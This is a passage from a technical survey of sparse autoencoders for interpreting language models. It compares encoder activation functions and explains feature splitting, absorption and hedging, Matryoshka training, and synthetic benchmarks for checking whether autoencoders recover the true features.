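Here gᵢ⁺ and gᵢ⁻ are positive scales for the two sides. As in a Gated autoencoder, the sparsity penalty applies only to the gate, and a second reconstruction with a frozen decoder trains the gate. Without this second reconstruction, 98% of the latents died. Separate scales for the two sides were unnecessary, and Wieciech and colleagues recommend a single scale and a single threshold.

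They compared autoencoders with 16,384 signed latents against Gated ones with 32,768 ordinary latents, at three sites in each of two language models. At an L0 of 64, signed latents changed the share of variance explained by between -0.008 and +0.022, and reduced the share of dead latents by 35 to 82 percentage points. When they halved the Gated autoencoder's width to match, signed latents still had a clear advantage at the MLP outputs but were slightly worse at one residual-stream site. The smaller dictionary therefore does not fully explain the benefits.

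A blinded audit seldom found nameable opposite meanings in the two sides of a signed latent, or in pairs of Gated latents with nearly opposite directions. This would be expected if many of the pairs resemble those in the 2022 toy model, where unrelated features had opposite directions because that arrangement saved space. Signed latents save parameters and can reduce the number of dead latents, but each may need two separate labels, so they do not necessarily make the dictionary easier to interpret.

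Training can also collapse. In some runs with 32,768 signed latents in the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B, reconstruction was far worse than that of an autoencoder that always outputs the average activation. Wieciech and colleagues traced the collapse to the point when the thresholds began to train. Starting with small thresholds and resetting those of dead latents prevented it.

### The same readouts through each encoder

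An invented activation illustrates the differences. Its readouts along five perpendicular directions are 2.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and −0.8, and b is zero. The L1, Gated and p-annealing rows use λ = 0.4, and the JumpReLU and signed thresholds are √0.4, or about 0.63. TopK keeps k = 2 readouts, and BatchTopK keeps an average of 2 per activation over a batch of two. The other activation in that batch has one readout of 1.5 and no others above 0.2.

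| Method | Latent values | γ | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 1.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.1, 0 | 0.87 | soft thresholding |
| Gated | 2.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 1 | hard thresholding, cut-off set by an L1 penalty |
| JumpReLU | 2.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0, 0 | 1 | hard thresholding |
| TopK | 2.0, 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | rank selection |
| BatchTopK | 2.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0, 0 | 1 | rank selection over the batch |
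| p-annealing, p = 0.2 | 1.98, 0.85, 0.64, 0, 0 | 0.98 | between soft and hard thresholding |
| Signed gated | 2.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0, −0.8 | 1 | hard thresholding on both sides |

With this λ, the Gated encoder selects the same four latents as the L1 encoder but gives them their full strengths. A larger λ would remove the readout of 0.3 without affecting the other three, but in the L1 encoder it would weaken them further. The p-annealing row gives the values that minimise the loss for this activation. A ReLU encoder can only approximate them because it cannot subtract a different amount from each strength.

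TopK doesn't shrink any values here, but its squared error is 1.22, compared with 0.80 for the L1 encoder. It omits the readout of 0.7 entirely, which adds more error than slightly reducing every value. Removing shrinkage improves the reconstruction only if the method also selects the right latents.

### Refitting only the strengths

A lower error with TopK could come from better latent values, a better choice of which latents are active, or better decoder directions. Gao and colleagues proposed a test that isolates the effect of the values. It keeps the same latents active on each activation, freezes the decoder, and adjusts only the latents' values to minimise the reconstruction error. If the L1 penalty has weakened the latents, refitting should raise their values on average.

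Bal repeated this test in 2026 on a toy eight-dimensional model that represented 22 of its 32 features well. Both autoencoders had 128 latents, and the test used 5,000 held-out activations.

| Training | L0 | Reduction in error after refitting | Average change in strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.23 | 91.2% | +22.5% |
| TopK | 4.00 | 64.8% | −0.05% |

The 22.5% rise is direct evidence of shrinkage. TopK shows no such bias, but the 64.8% reduction in its error means its strengths were still far from optimal. Some were too high and others too low, so the errors cancelled in the average. Bal attributes the remaining error to imperfect training. The amortisation gap of a one-step encoder probably also contributes.

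The figures also suggest that poor selection of latents was not the L1 autoencoder's main problem in this case. Before refitting, the average errors at about this sparsity were 0.0143 for L1 and 0.0106 for TopK. Applying the percentages gives errors of roughly 0.0013 and 0.0037 after refitting, so the refitted L1 autoencoder would reconstruct better. The comparison is rough because the L1 autoencoder used slightly more latents and the averages come from several training runs.

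This is consistent with the small gain from rescaling in the one-layer language model. Rescaling applies the same correction to a latent on every input, whereas refitting is done separately for each activation, so it can correct errors from overlapping directions that a fixed scale and offset would miss. Bal's model is also tiny, and these effects may be much larger or smaller in a language model.

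### Which functions are in use

No single activation function has become standard. Gemma Scope, the large set of autoencoders that Google DeepMind released for Gemma 2 in 2024, uses JumpReLU. OpenAI's public autoencoders for GPT-2, from the same year, use TopK. Gated autoencoders remain a common baseline, as in Wieciech and colleagues' 2026 work. Older autoencoders with an L1 penalty are also still in use, and Bal used one in 2026 for experiments on GPT-2 small.

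The choice matters to anyone who uses how strongly latents activate, not just whether they do. Bal notes that L1 shrinkage can affect rankings of features by strength, alarms that go off above a set value, and comparisons between inputs. A cut-off chosen for a latent in a JumpReLU autoencoder may be too high for a similar latent trained with an L1 penalty, even if both have learned the same direction.

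## Why do some latents still mix or miss features?

JumpReLU and TopK remove most of the shrinkage, but they still train a dictionary to reconstruct activations accurately from a few active latents. The dictionary that does this best does not always contain the network's features. This can happen even when the feature directions are perpendicular and do not interfere, so the problem comes from the training objective, and a better threshold does not fix it.

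### Splitting

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same layer, several specific latents often replace one general latent. This is feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues first described. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for question marks, periods and commas. Each new latent is easy to interpret, but none represents punctuation in general. The general punctuation direction remains only as a component of the three specific latents.

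Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured feature splitting on the first letters of words. They trained probes on only the k most informative latents, increasing k one at a time. They counted a split when an extra latent raised the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases detected). In one Gemma Scope autoencoder, the feature "starts with L" had split into a latent for lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L". Sparser autoencoders split features more often. The researchers don't consider this kind of splitting a serious problem, since both latents are easy to find.

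A dictionary may not be a complete list of basic features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. They found that latents from a large dictionary were often combinations of latents from a smaller one. In one example from this line of work, a latent for "Einstein" separated into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". When the researchers doubled the size of a dictionary, only about a third of the latents in the larger one represented anything new. They recommend choosing the size that suits the task, unless a different method can find basic units.

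Sparsity can also favour latents for combinations of unrelated features. Suppose "red" and "triangle" have perpendicular directions and both have value 1. With two separate latents, the L1 penalty is 2λ. A single "red triangle" latent along the direction halfway between them has value 1.41, so the penalty is 1.41λ. Ten colours and ten shapes require 20 separate latents but 100 combined ones, so a larger dictionary has more room for combined latents.

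### Absorption

Splitting can also be incomplete, so that the general latent survives but stops responding in some cases. Suppose that 10% of activations contain a dog, 30% contain some other animal, and the rest contain neither. The features "animal" and "dog" have perpendicular directions of length 1. Every dog is an animal, so an activation with a dog contains both directions. Two dictionaries reconstruct all these activations exactly:

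| Activation contains | Separate latents: animal, dog | Absorbing latents: animal, dog |
|---|---|---|
| another animal | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| a dog | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

In the absorbing dictionary, the dog latent's direction is the sum of the two feature directions, rescaled to length 1. The animal latent subtracts the dog direction in its encoder, so its value is 0 on dogs and 1 on other animals. Absorption lowers the average L1 penalty from 0.5λ to 0.44λ. Changing the activation function doesn't remove the incentive for absorption. A JumpReLU autoencoder's penalty counts active latents, so its average falls further, from 0.5λ to 0.4λ. TopK has no penalty, but absorption frees one of the k places for another feature.

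Chanin and colleagues prove that, for two such features, partial absorption also gives perfect reconstruction, and that the L1 penalty falls steadily as absorption increases. Costa and Tolooshams cite a 2026 analysis by Dorrell that explains both splitting and absorption from the conditions an optimal L1 dictionary must satisfy, without assuming any true set of features.

In a simulation with four perpendicular features, an autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When a specific feature occurred only with a general one, the autoencoder learned the absorbing dictionary. Even when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent fell from 1 to 0.67 whenever both features were present. A general latent can therefore have a low value because a specific latent carries part of the feature, rather than because the feature is weak.

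Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a language model using a spelling task, because its correct answers are known. They prompted the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 for the first letter of a word and trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at that word. They then found the latent whose encoder weights were most similar to each probe. None of the Gemma Scope autoencoders they tested, which had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, were as accurate as the probes.

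Latent 6510 in layer 3 appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it is inactive on "short", although the probe for S classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but on "short" it is about five times as strong as latent 6510 usually is, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

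Two interventions support this explanation. Setting latent 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than setting any other latent to zero. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. This suggests that the latent influences the spelling through the part of it that points along "starts with S".

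The researchers then counted such cases across hundreds of autoencoders. They looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that all of the letter's main latents missed. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the answer and its direction was at least slightly similar to the probe's. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including L1 and TopK autoencoders on two other models. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders.

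These counts are probably too low because they leave out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent stays weakly active. The method also fails after layer 17, where the model has moved the information about the letter to another position. First letters are an unusually clear hierarchy, so the rates may not carry over to less definite concepts, but the mechanism needs only a specific feature that nearly always implies a general one. The resulting gaps are easy to overlook because researchers usually interpret a latent from the inputs that activate it most strongly, which exclude those it misses.

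### Hedging

A smaller dictionary leaves less room for specific latents that could absorb general ones, but it can also cause a latent to mix features. Suppose the autoencoder in the animal example has only one latent and no bias. If the latent represents "animal" exactly and ignores "dog", the average squared error is 0.10. A direction made of 0.96 parts "animal" and 0.29 parts "dog" lowers the error to 0.07, because it reconstructs dogs considerably better and other animals only slightly worse.

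Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, analyse this case with the same frequencies and also find that the loss is lowest when the latent mixes the features. Adding an L1 penalty did not move the minimum. They call this effect hedging, and it requires only that the features are correlated, not that they form a strict hierarchy. If two features tend to avoid each other, the latent for one gains a negative component of the other, and a stronger penalty doesn't correct this either. A stronger penalty helped when the features were positively correlated but could also occur separately, because the mixed latent was then active more often than a pure one. When the features were independent, the latent had the correct direction, but the decoder's offset b picked up some of the missing feature.

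Hedging and absorption respond to the width of the dictionary in opposite ways:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | fewer active latents | lower reconstruction error |
| Features involved | one nearly always implies the other | any correlated features |
| Latents | both features have one | only one feature has one |
| Effect on the general latent | its encoder excludes the specific feature | its encoder and decoder both include some of it |
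| A wider dictionary | makes it worse | makes it better |

The true features of a language model are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues tested a consequence of hedging. If an old latent contains part of a missing feature, it should lose that part when the feature gets its own latent. They trained autoencoders on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents, and trained them on another 250 million. For comparison, they continued training the original autoencoders on the same additional tokens without adding latents. They measured how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones, and subtracted the movement along random directions.

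By this measure, hedging in Gemma 2 was much stronger in dictionaries with 4,096 or fewer latents. It fell as the width increased but remained above zero even at 65,536 latents, the largest size they tried. In one case they added a single latent, which came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking style sheets. The toy examples predict this kind of related pair, but this is one selected case.

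### Too few or too many active latents

A dictionary with a latent for every feature can still mix features if too few latents are allowed to be active at once. When "animal" and "dog" are both present but only one latent can be active, a latent that contains some of both reduces the error, as it does in a dictionary with only one latent.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) demonstrated this in *Sparse but Wrong* with five perpendicular features, with an average of two active at a time. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. With an L0 of 1.8, training moved the autoencoder away from the correct dictionary even though it started there. If one feature was correlated with the other four, their latents gained a component of it with the same sign as the correlation.

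In a larger version with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, the researchers compared two dictionaries at an L0 of 5. The learned dictionary, which had mixed directions, had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct one had an error of 4.88. They also prove that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low. The common practice of ranking autoencoder designs by reconstruction error at equal L0 can therefore favour the wrong dictionary. This weakens the case for JumpReLU and Gated autoencoders insofar as that case rests on such comparisons.

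At an L0 of 18, the autoencoder also learned mixed directions, but many of its latents were still correct, whereas at 5 every latent was affected. This may be partly because extra active latents let many dictionaries reconstruct the data well, so mixed ones have no particular advantage. The starting L0 also matters. An autoencoder that started with an L0 of 20 and ended at 11 learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 never fully recovered.

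Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest an indirect measure, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. Mixed latents share components, so their directions are more similar, and in the toy model this average was lowest at the true L0. They then trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 and on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. In both, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and probes that read only a few latents worked best at around the same value. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

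This is better evidence that very low values are harmful than that 200 is correct. Some of the similarity curves are nearly flat over a wide range, and the researchers recommend the measure mainly for ruling out bad values. In the spelling study, the cleanest first-letter latents came from autoencoders with an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. The best value may also differ between latents. At an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma 2 seemed to have become purer and others more mixed. JumpReLU autoencoders did better than BatchTopK ones at high L0, probably because each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold, but both did badly at low L0.

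### Matryoshka training

Bussmann and colleagues developed a method to keep general and specific latents in the same dictionary. They named it after Russian nesting dolls, since every dictionary contains smaller ones. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose several prefix lengths, such as the first 128, the first 512, and so on up to the whole dictionary. Each prefix must reconstruct the activation by itself, so training minimises

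Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents and the sum runs over the prefix lengths. As in TopK training, an extra loss revives dead latents.

In the animal example, suppose the smallest prefix contains the animal latent but not the dog latent. If the animal latent is inactive on a dog, the prefix reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2. If it is active at value 1, the error is only 1. Absorption therefore adds 0.1 to the prefix's average error, which outweighs the reduction in the penalty unless λ is large. Once the animal latent is also active on dogs, the dog latent only needs to represent what distinguishes dogs from other animals.

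Bussmann and colleagues tested the method on artificial features arranged in a tree, in which a feature could occur only if its parent did. In a standard autoencoder, parent latents switched off when their children were active. The Matryoshka autoencoder kept the parents active and recovered the true directions with only small errors. In tests on a language model trained on children's stories, absorption appeared in standard autoencoders as the dictionary grew. In an autoencoder with 300 latents, one latent responded to female words and names, including "Lily". In an autoencoder with 1,000, "Lily" had its own latent, and the latent for female words and names no longer responded to it.

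On Gemma 2, with an L0 of 40, Matryoshka autoencoders had much less absorption than standard ones, and their decoder directions were less similar to one another. As expected, they also explained slightly less of the variance, because the early latents must work for the small prefixes as well as the full dictionary. Training also takes somewhat longer, depending on the number of prefixes.

The small prefixes are also narrow autoencoders, so hedging occurs in them. A prefix with only the animal latent has its lowest error when the latent's direction includes 0.29 parts "dog". The later dog latent does not change this, because the prefix cannot use it. Matryoshka training reduces absorption but increases hedging.

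In the encoder of a general latent, absorption subtracts the specific feature, while hedging adds some of it. Chanin and colleagues balance these opposite errors by giving each prefix's loss its own weight. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, giving the small prefix a weight of 0.25 made the errors nearly cancel. On Gemma 2, they used five prefixes and gave each 0.75 times the weight of the next larger prefix, so the smallest had a weight of about 0.32. This scored better than both standard and ordinary Matryoshka training on several measures, but one measure of how well the latents separate concepts was better with larger weights for the small prefixes, and the researchers could not explain why. They also show that a single weight per prefix cannot always balance every pair of features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points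 out that the nested order also does not ensure that separate training runs will find the same features.

### When several decompositions are valid

An activation may have more than one correct decomposition, although we have so far assumed there is only one for training to find or miss. Lucius Bushnaq gives the example of a network that represents a thousand animals in a space of only 50 dimensions. Fifty attribute directions, such as size, furriness and tail length, span this space, and each animal's direction is a weighted sum of them. Some parts of the network read the animal directions, to look up facts about elephants, for instance, while others read the attributes. When the text mentions an elephant, "elephant at value 1" and a list of 50 attribute values both describe the activation exactly.

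The network uses both sets of features, but a dictionary's latents cannot have the correct values for both. Their weighted sum has to equal the activation, and adding the elephant direction and all its attributes at full strength gives twice the activation. Halving every value would correct the sum, but the values themselves would be wrong. With halved values, a part of the network that reads just the elephant direction would seem to get half its input from the elephant latent and half from 50 attribute latents. In practice, a sparsity penalty would favour the elephant latent alone, so the attribute latents would be zero even though the elephant has those attributes. This resembles absorption, but training the attribute latents to stay active would not solve it, because the sum would again be too large.

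Critics of the example reply that the attributes are the real units and the animals are only common combinations of them, like "red triangle". On this view, a good dictionary would learn the 50 attributes and leave out the animals. That dictionary would be simpler, but it would omit directions that the network reads in a single step. Every animal also has some value for size and furriness, so the attributes are not sparse among the animals, and a method that relies on sparsity may not find them. They could still be sparse over all text if little of it mentions animals.

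Another reply is that each animal might have its own label direction, separate from its attributes. An elephant's activation would then be the sum of its label and its attributes, and an ordinary dictionary could represent both without counting anything twice. That would avoid the problem only by changing the example, in which the attributes alone determine the animal directions. Whether a network has separate labels is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between concepts.

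Another option is to choose the shortest description for each input. An ordinary rabbit would need only the "rabbit" latent, while an unusually cute one would need "rabbit" and a little extra "cute". This may suit a human reader. However, the "cute" latent would be zero on an ordinary rabbit, while a part of the network that reads the "cute" direction would still receive a positive value, because the rabbit direction has its own "cute" component. To predict what that part does, one would have to add this component back in.

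A sparse search has a definite answer here, since one active animal is clearly sparser than 50 attributes. The objection is that this answer may leave out values that the network uses. How often this happens in language models depends on how often they use the same directions at two levels of detail. The "Einstein" latent that splits into "German" and "physicist" is a plausible example, but the split alone does not show that the network uses either level.

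## Do sparse autoencoders find the right features when the answer is known?

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so it is hard to check whether a sparse autoencoder has found them. With synthetic activations, researchers choose the feature directions and how often each feature is active. They give the autoencoder only the sums of the active directions, then compare what it learned with the true features. Researchers at Conjecture recovered nearly all the features this way in 2022, but they used only twice as many directions as dimensions. Three studies from 2026 either make the test harder or look more closely at what counts as a match.

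### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features. Each feature was active independently of the others, with a strength usually near 1, and about 20 were active at a time. All features were equally common in one version of the test, while in the other their rates ranged from about one activation in 300,000 to one in 16, with a few common features and many rare ones. The settings favoured the autoencoders, which had one latent per feature and a target L0 of 20. The researchers compared each true direction with the most similar decoder direction.

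| Training | Features recovered, equal rates | Features recovered, long-tailed rates |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With equal rates, BatchTopK learned a direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features, but it still explained about 67% of the variance, as did JumpReLU and Matryoshka. With long-tailed rates, all four types explained about 71%, although TopK recovered about five times as many features as the others. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its input moderately well even when most of its directions are wrong. These autoencoders left nearly a third of the variance unexplained, so the results are weaker evidence about autoencoders that reconstruct almost perfectly.

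The recovery rate counts every feature once, whereas explained variance gives more weight to common features. The long-tailed distribution implies that the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for about 99%. Korznikov and colleagues found that the autoencoders recovered almost exclusively the most common features. The 43% of features that TopK recovered therefore probably include nearly all those present in a typical activation, while the features that the other three recovered probably include about half.

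The much better dictionary did not reconstruct better, probably because a one-step encoder can't make good use of the true directions in so narrow a layer. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, the interference on a readout has a standard deviation of √(20/100), or about 0.45, against a signal of 1. With equal rates, an encoder that read every feature along its true direction and kept the 20 largest readouts would pick out only about seven active features. The true dictionary may therefore have little advantage in reconstruction, so training would only weakly favor it.

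TopK succeeds with equal rates, so training can find the directions anyway. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this success to the fixed number of latents per activation, which they think leaves less room for alternative solutions than fixing only the total across a batch. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

### A larger test with correlation and hierarchy

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a benchmark with more of the structure that causes trouble in language models. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. The invented example of a single threshold used the same numbers, and its interference had a standard deviation of 0.21.

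To generate an activation, the program draws a random number for each feature, with some correlation between features, and switches on every feature whose number is above its cut-off. Common features have lower cut-offs. The program then applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, arranged in 128 trees where each parent has four children. A child can be active only if its parent is, and two children of the same parent are never active together, just as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both. A child's strength also increases with its parent's.

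The recommended autoencoder has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because dictionaries for language models are probably also too small. Two scores compare it with the truth:

- The matching score pairs each latent with a different feature, choosing the pairs so that their total absolute cosine similarity is as high as possible. The score is the average similarity over the pairs, and it is 1 if every latent has exactly the direction of its feature.
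- The F1 score compares each latent with the feature whose direction is most similar. Any value above zero counts as a detection of that feature. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), averaged over all latents.

The matching score depends only on the decoder, while F1 also depends on whether the encoder activates the latent at the right times.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of autoencoder on 200 million activations each, at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best scores on both measures despite their poor reconstruction, with F1 reaching about 0.88. JumpReLU and BatchTopK had similar scores. Raising L0 increased recall but lowered precision for all five types.

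For comparison, the researchers used labels to train a logistic-regression probe for each of the 4,096 most common features. The probes had an average F1 of 0.974. On average, 2% of their detections were wrong, and they missed 3% of the true occurrences. With equal precision and recall, an F1 of 0.88 would mean that 12% of detections were wrong and 12% of true occurrences were missed.

A probe applies a threshold to a weighted sum, just as a one-step encoder does, so an encoder with the right weights and a separate threshold for each latent could have detected these features about as well as the probes did. The gap must therefore come mainly from how training chooses the weights and thresholds, rather than from the limits of a single step.

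Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck lies in the autoencoders and their training. Their features are linear directions by construction, so a failure of the linear representation hypothesis cannot explain the imperfect recovery. One objection is that with only one latent for every four features, a dictionary can lower its loss by mixing features, as in hedging, however well it is trained. They reply that dictionaries for language models also have too few latents, so a good design should recover clean features anyway. This is a reasonable goal, but the standard setting does not separate the effect of a small dictionary from other faults in training.

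Changing the data gave some support to earlier explanations. Stronger correlations raised the explained variance of most autoencoders and slightly lowered F1, as one would expect if latents mix correlated features. Making each feature's strength vary much more raised the matching scores but lowered F1. The directions became easier to learn, but weak activations were hard to tell from interference. In this setting, the standard L1 autoencoder had the highest matching score, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cannot explain.

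### Better reconstruction from worse features

The fifth type, a matching pursuit autoencoder, has no separate encoder and instead selects latents one at a time. Training minimises only the squared error. On this benchmark it had the highest explained variance but poor matching and F1 scores, although one might expect it to handle superposition better than a one-step encoder because it can account for features it has already found.

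To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the layer's width from 1,536 down to 256 dimensions and trained every autoencoder at an L0 of 25. As the layer narrowed, the interference on a readout rose from about 0.15 to 0.36, and every type of autoencoder except matching pursuit explained less of the variance. Matching pursuit explained more, but its matching and F1 scores fell.

A rough calculation suggests how this can happen. Suppose the unexplained part of an activation contains none of the dictionary's features. One of the 4,096 directions will still overlap with it by chance, and the overlap is larger when there are fewer dimensions. Subtracting the best-fitting of 4,096 random directions removes about 1% of the unexplained part's squared length in 1,536 dimensions, but about 5% in 256. After 25 selections, the total removed is roughly 20% and 70%, respectively. In a narrow layer,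 matching pursuit can therefore reconstruct much of an activation from directions unrelated to its features.

A one-step encoder is less able to do this because it computes every latent from the original activation, so it cannot choose one to fit what the others leave unexplained. On this benchmark, something is always left unexplained because three quarters of the features have no latent of their own. In matching pursuit, the false selections probably also damage the dictionary, since training adjusts the direction of every active latent.

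Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this is why simple encoders are so hard to beat in practice. The result partly supports Bricken and colleagues' worry about encoders that are too powerful, though the danger here is invented combinations of directions. However, sparse coding did better than an ordinary autoencoder in O'Neill and colleagues' much smaller test, so a stronger search is not always harmful.

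### How much the design of the test matters

The two synthetic tests give quite different impressions. In one, most types of autoencoder miss over 90% of the features, while in the other, the best latents are fairly good detectors. The tests differ in several ways that could contribute to this. (The interference figures, and the overlap in the left-hand column, are plain arithmetic for random directions.)

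| | Korznikov and colleagues | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso |
|---|---|---|
| Features and dimensions | 3,200 in 100 | 16,384 in 768 |
| Active at once | about 20 | 34 |
| Interference on a readout, for a signal of 1 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Typical overlap with the nearest other direction | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Relations between features | none | correlation and hierarchy |
| Latents per feature | 1 | 1/4 |
| What the main score averages over | all features | latents |

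The interference is more than twice as strong in the smaller test, which makes the active features much harder to identify. The smaller test's long-tailed version also includes features over a hundred times rarer than the rarest in the larger one. The scoring makes a large difference too. Korznikov and colleagues' score is based on how many of all the true features an autoencoder finds, while the matching score only measures whether the features it learned are true ones. An autoencoder with a perfect matching score on the larger benchmark would have found only 4,096 of 16,384 features, or 25%.

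However, the choice of data cannot fully explain why the results differ. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four types of autoencoder on SynthSAEBench and measured the average cosine similarity between features and their closest matches. At an L0 of 20, TopK scored 0.64, JumpReLU 0.44, BatchTopK 0.32 and Matryoshka 0.31. The order was the same at an L0 of 100. Matryoshka training was therefore the worst of the four on the benchmark where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found it the best of five.

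Training details are the most likely cause. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had many dead latents in their Matryoshka autoencoders at low L0, and reduced the number with an extra loss for each prefix, which improved the scores. They also tuned the JumpReLU settings for synthetic data. The two studies also use different matching rules, since only the matching score prevents two features from sharing a latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, so their results neither support nor contradict its large lead. An obvious next experiment is to train TopK with their procedure. Until then, either study's ranking of designs may partly reflect how well each design was tuned.

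It is also unclear which level of interference is more realistic. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would produce an overlap of 0.15 in a layer of about 2,000 dimensions, roughly the width of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. By that standard, the smaller test is far too crowded. But interference also depends on how many features are active. If about 200 are active at once in Gemma 2, as the similarity curves in *Sparse but Wrong* tentatively suggest, the interference in its 2,304 dimensions is √(200/2304), or about 0.29, which is between the levels in the two tests.

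### Latents that match a feature but never respond to it

A latent's direction can match a feature almost perfectly even if the latent is never active when the feature is present. Bal, an independent researcher, looked for such cases in the eight-dimensional toy model from the refitting test, where the 22 well-represented features are known. The study is small, but Bal examined each latent individually.

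For each feature, Bal selected the latent with the highest absolute cosine similarity, then ran three checks:

1. Present the feature alone in 500 activations and record how often the latent is active.
2. Set the latent to zero and measure how far the model's output for the feature falls. This is ablation, and its specificity is the fall divided by the average change in the outputs for the other features.
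3. Switch the latent on when the feature is absent and measure how far the feature's output rises. This is steering, and it has a specificity defined in the same way.

Bal compared a well-trained TopK autoencoder with a deliberately degraded one, each with 128 latents. The well-trained one used k = 4, and the degraded one used k = 13, which is far too many for a model with fewer than two active features on average. In the well-trained autoencoder, all 22 features had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.90, but two of these latents were never active when their feature was present. The median ablation specificity was 169. In the degraded autoencoder, 17 of the 22 latents were never active for their features, so the median specificity was zero.

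Bal's abstract presents the 17 as features that passed the 0.90 bar, but the detailed results name only one that did, with a similarity of 0.92. Autoencoders with this setting recovered 11% of the features on average, or two or three out of 22. Most of the 17 were therefore poor matches to begin with, and unsurprisingly their latents did not respond. When Bal retrained both autoencoders with a fully deterministic procedure, the well-trained one again had two inactive latents out of 22. In the degraded one, 18 features passed the bar, and three of their latents were never active. The change from two or three matches to 18 shows that the degraded case is unstable.

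The two inactive latents in the well-trained autoencoder are more informative, because their similarities were above 0.999. Both result from pairs of opposite directions, which the 2022 toy model also produced. The directions of features 1 and 8 have a cosine similarity of −0.9998. Latent 78 points along feature 1 and is active whenever that feature is present. It is also the latent with the highest absolute similarity to feature 8, but feature 8 gives it a negative readout, which the ReLU sets to zero. Features 0 and 5 share another latent in the same way. In the retrained degraded autoencoder, opposite pairs account for all three inactive latents.

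Bal calls this a structural problem that better training cannot remove, since a latent that matches feature 1 more exactly also matches the opposite of feature 8 more exactly. But the matching rule causes part of the problem. With signed similarity, latent 78 would score almost −1 for feature 8, so nobody would count it as a match. The audit checks only one latent per feature, so another of the 128 might point along feature 8 slightly less exactly and respond to it. The autoencoder could not reconstruct an activation that contains only feature 8 unless some combination of latents pointed along that feature and responded to it. The result is a good reason to keep track of signs, but it doesn't show that the autoencoder has lost the feature.

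This failure does not occur in the two larger tests, because random directions in 100 or 768 dimensions are almost never close to opposite. Trained networks might contain such pairs, however, and a latent from one of them can steer a feature without detecting it. Forcing latent 78 to a negative value raised the output for feature 8 with a specificity of 310, but switching it off had no effect. A signed latent, like those of Wieciech and colleagues, could respond to both features.

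Even among latents that do respond, cosine similarity predicted the effect of ablation better in the well-trained autoencoder (a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of specificity) than in the degraded one (0.47). Bal also tried the audit on GPT-2 small with 83 concepts, estimating each concept's direction from eight positive and eight negative prompts. Only seven concepts passed a lower threshold of 0.5, and the latent for one of them was never active. Seven concepts are too few to estimate how common the problem is.

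### From synthetic activations to real networks

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider their benchmark a minimum requirement, because a method that fails when features really are linear directions is unlikely to work on a language model. Korznikov and colleagues similarly argue that more realistic data would only make their test harder. Both arguments assume that real activations are at least as difficult in every respect, which need not be true. For example, a wider layer has less interference if the number of active features stays the same. Training also arranges the directions of correlated features, which may make some of them easier or harder to recover in a real network. In Prieto and colleagues' model of Wikipedia text, the months formed a circle, whereas both synthetic tests choose directions at random, regardless of which features occur together.

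Nobody knows how many features a language model has, how many are active at once or how strongly they overlap. So a recovery rate of 9% or an F1 of 0.88 on synthetic data does not estimate how well autoencoders do on language models. Some of a network's features may not be single directions, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn of "unknown unknowns" that no designer of synthetic data has thought to include. Synthetic activations from a random generator are not passed to later layers, so they cannot show whether a network uses a direction that an autoencoder finds.

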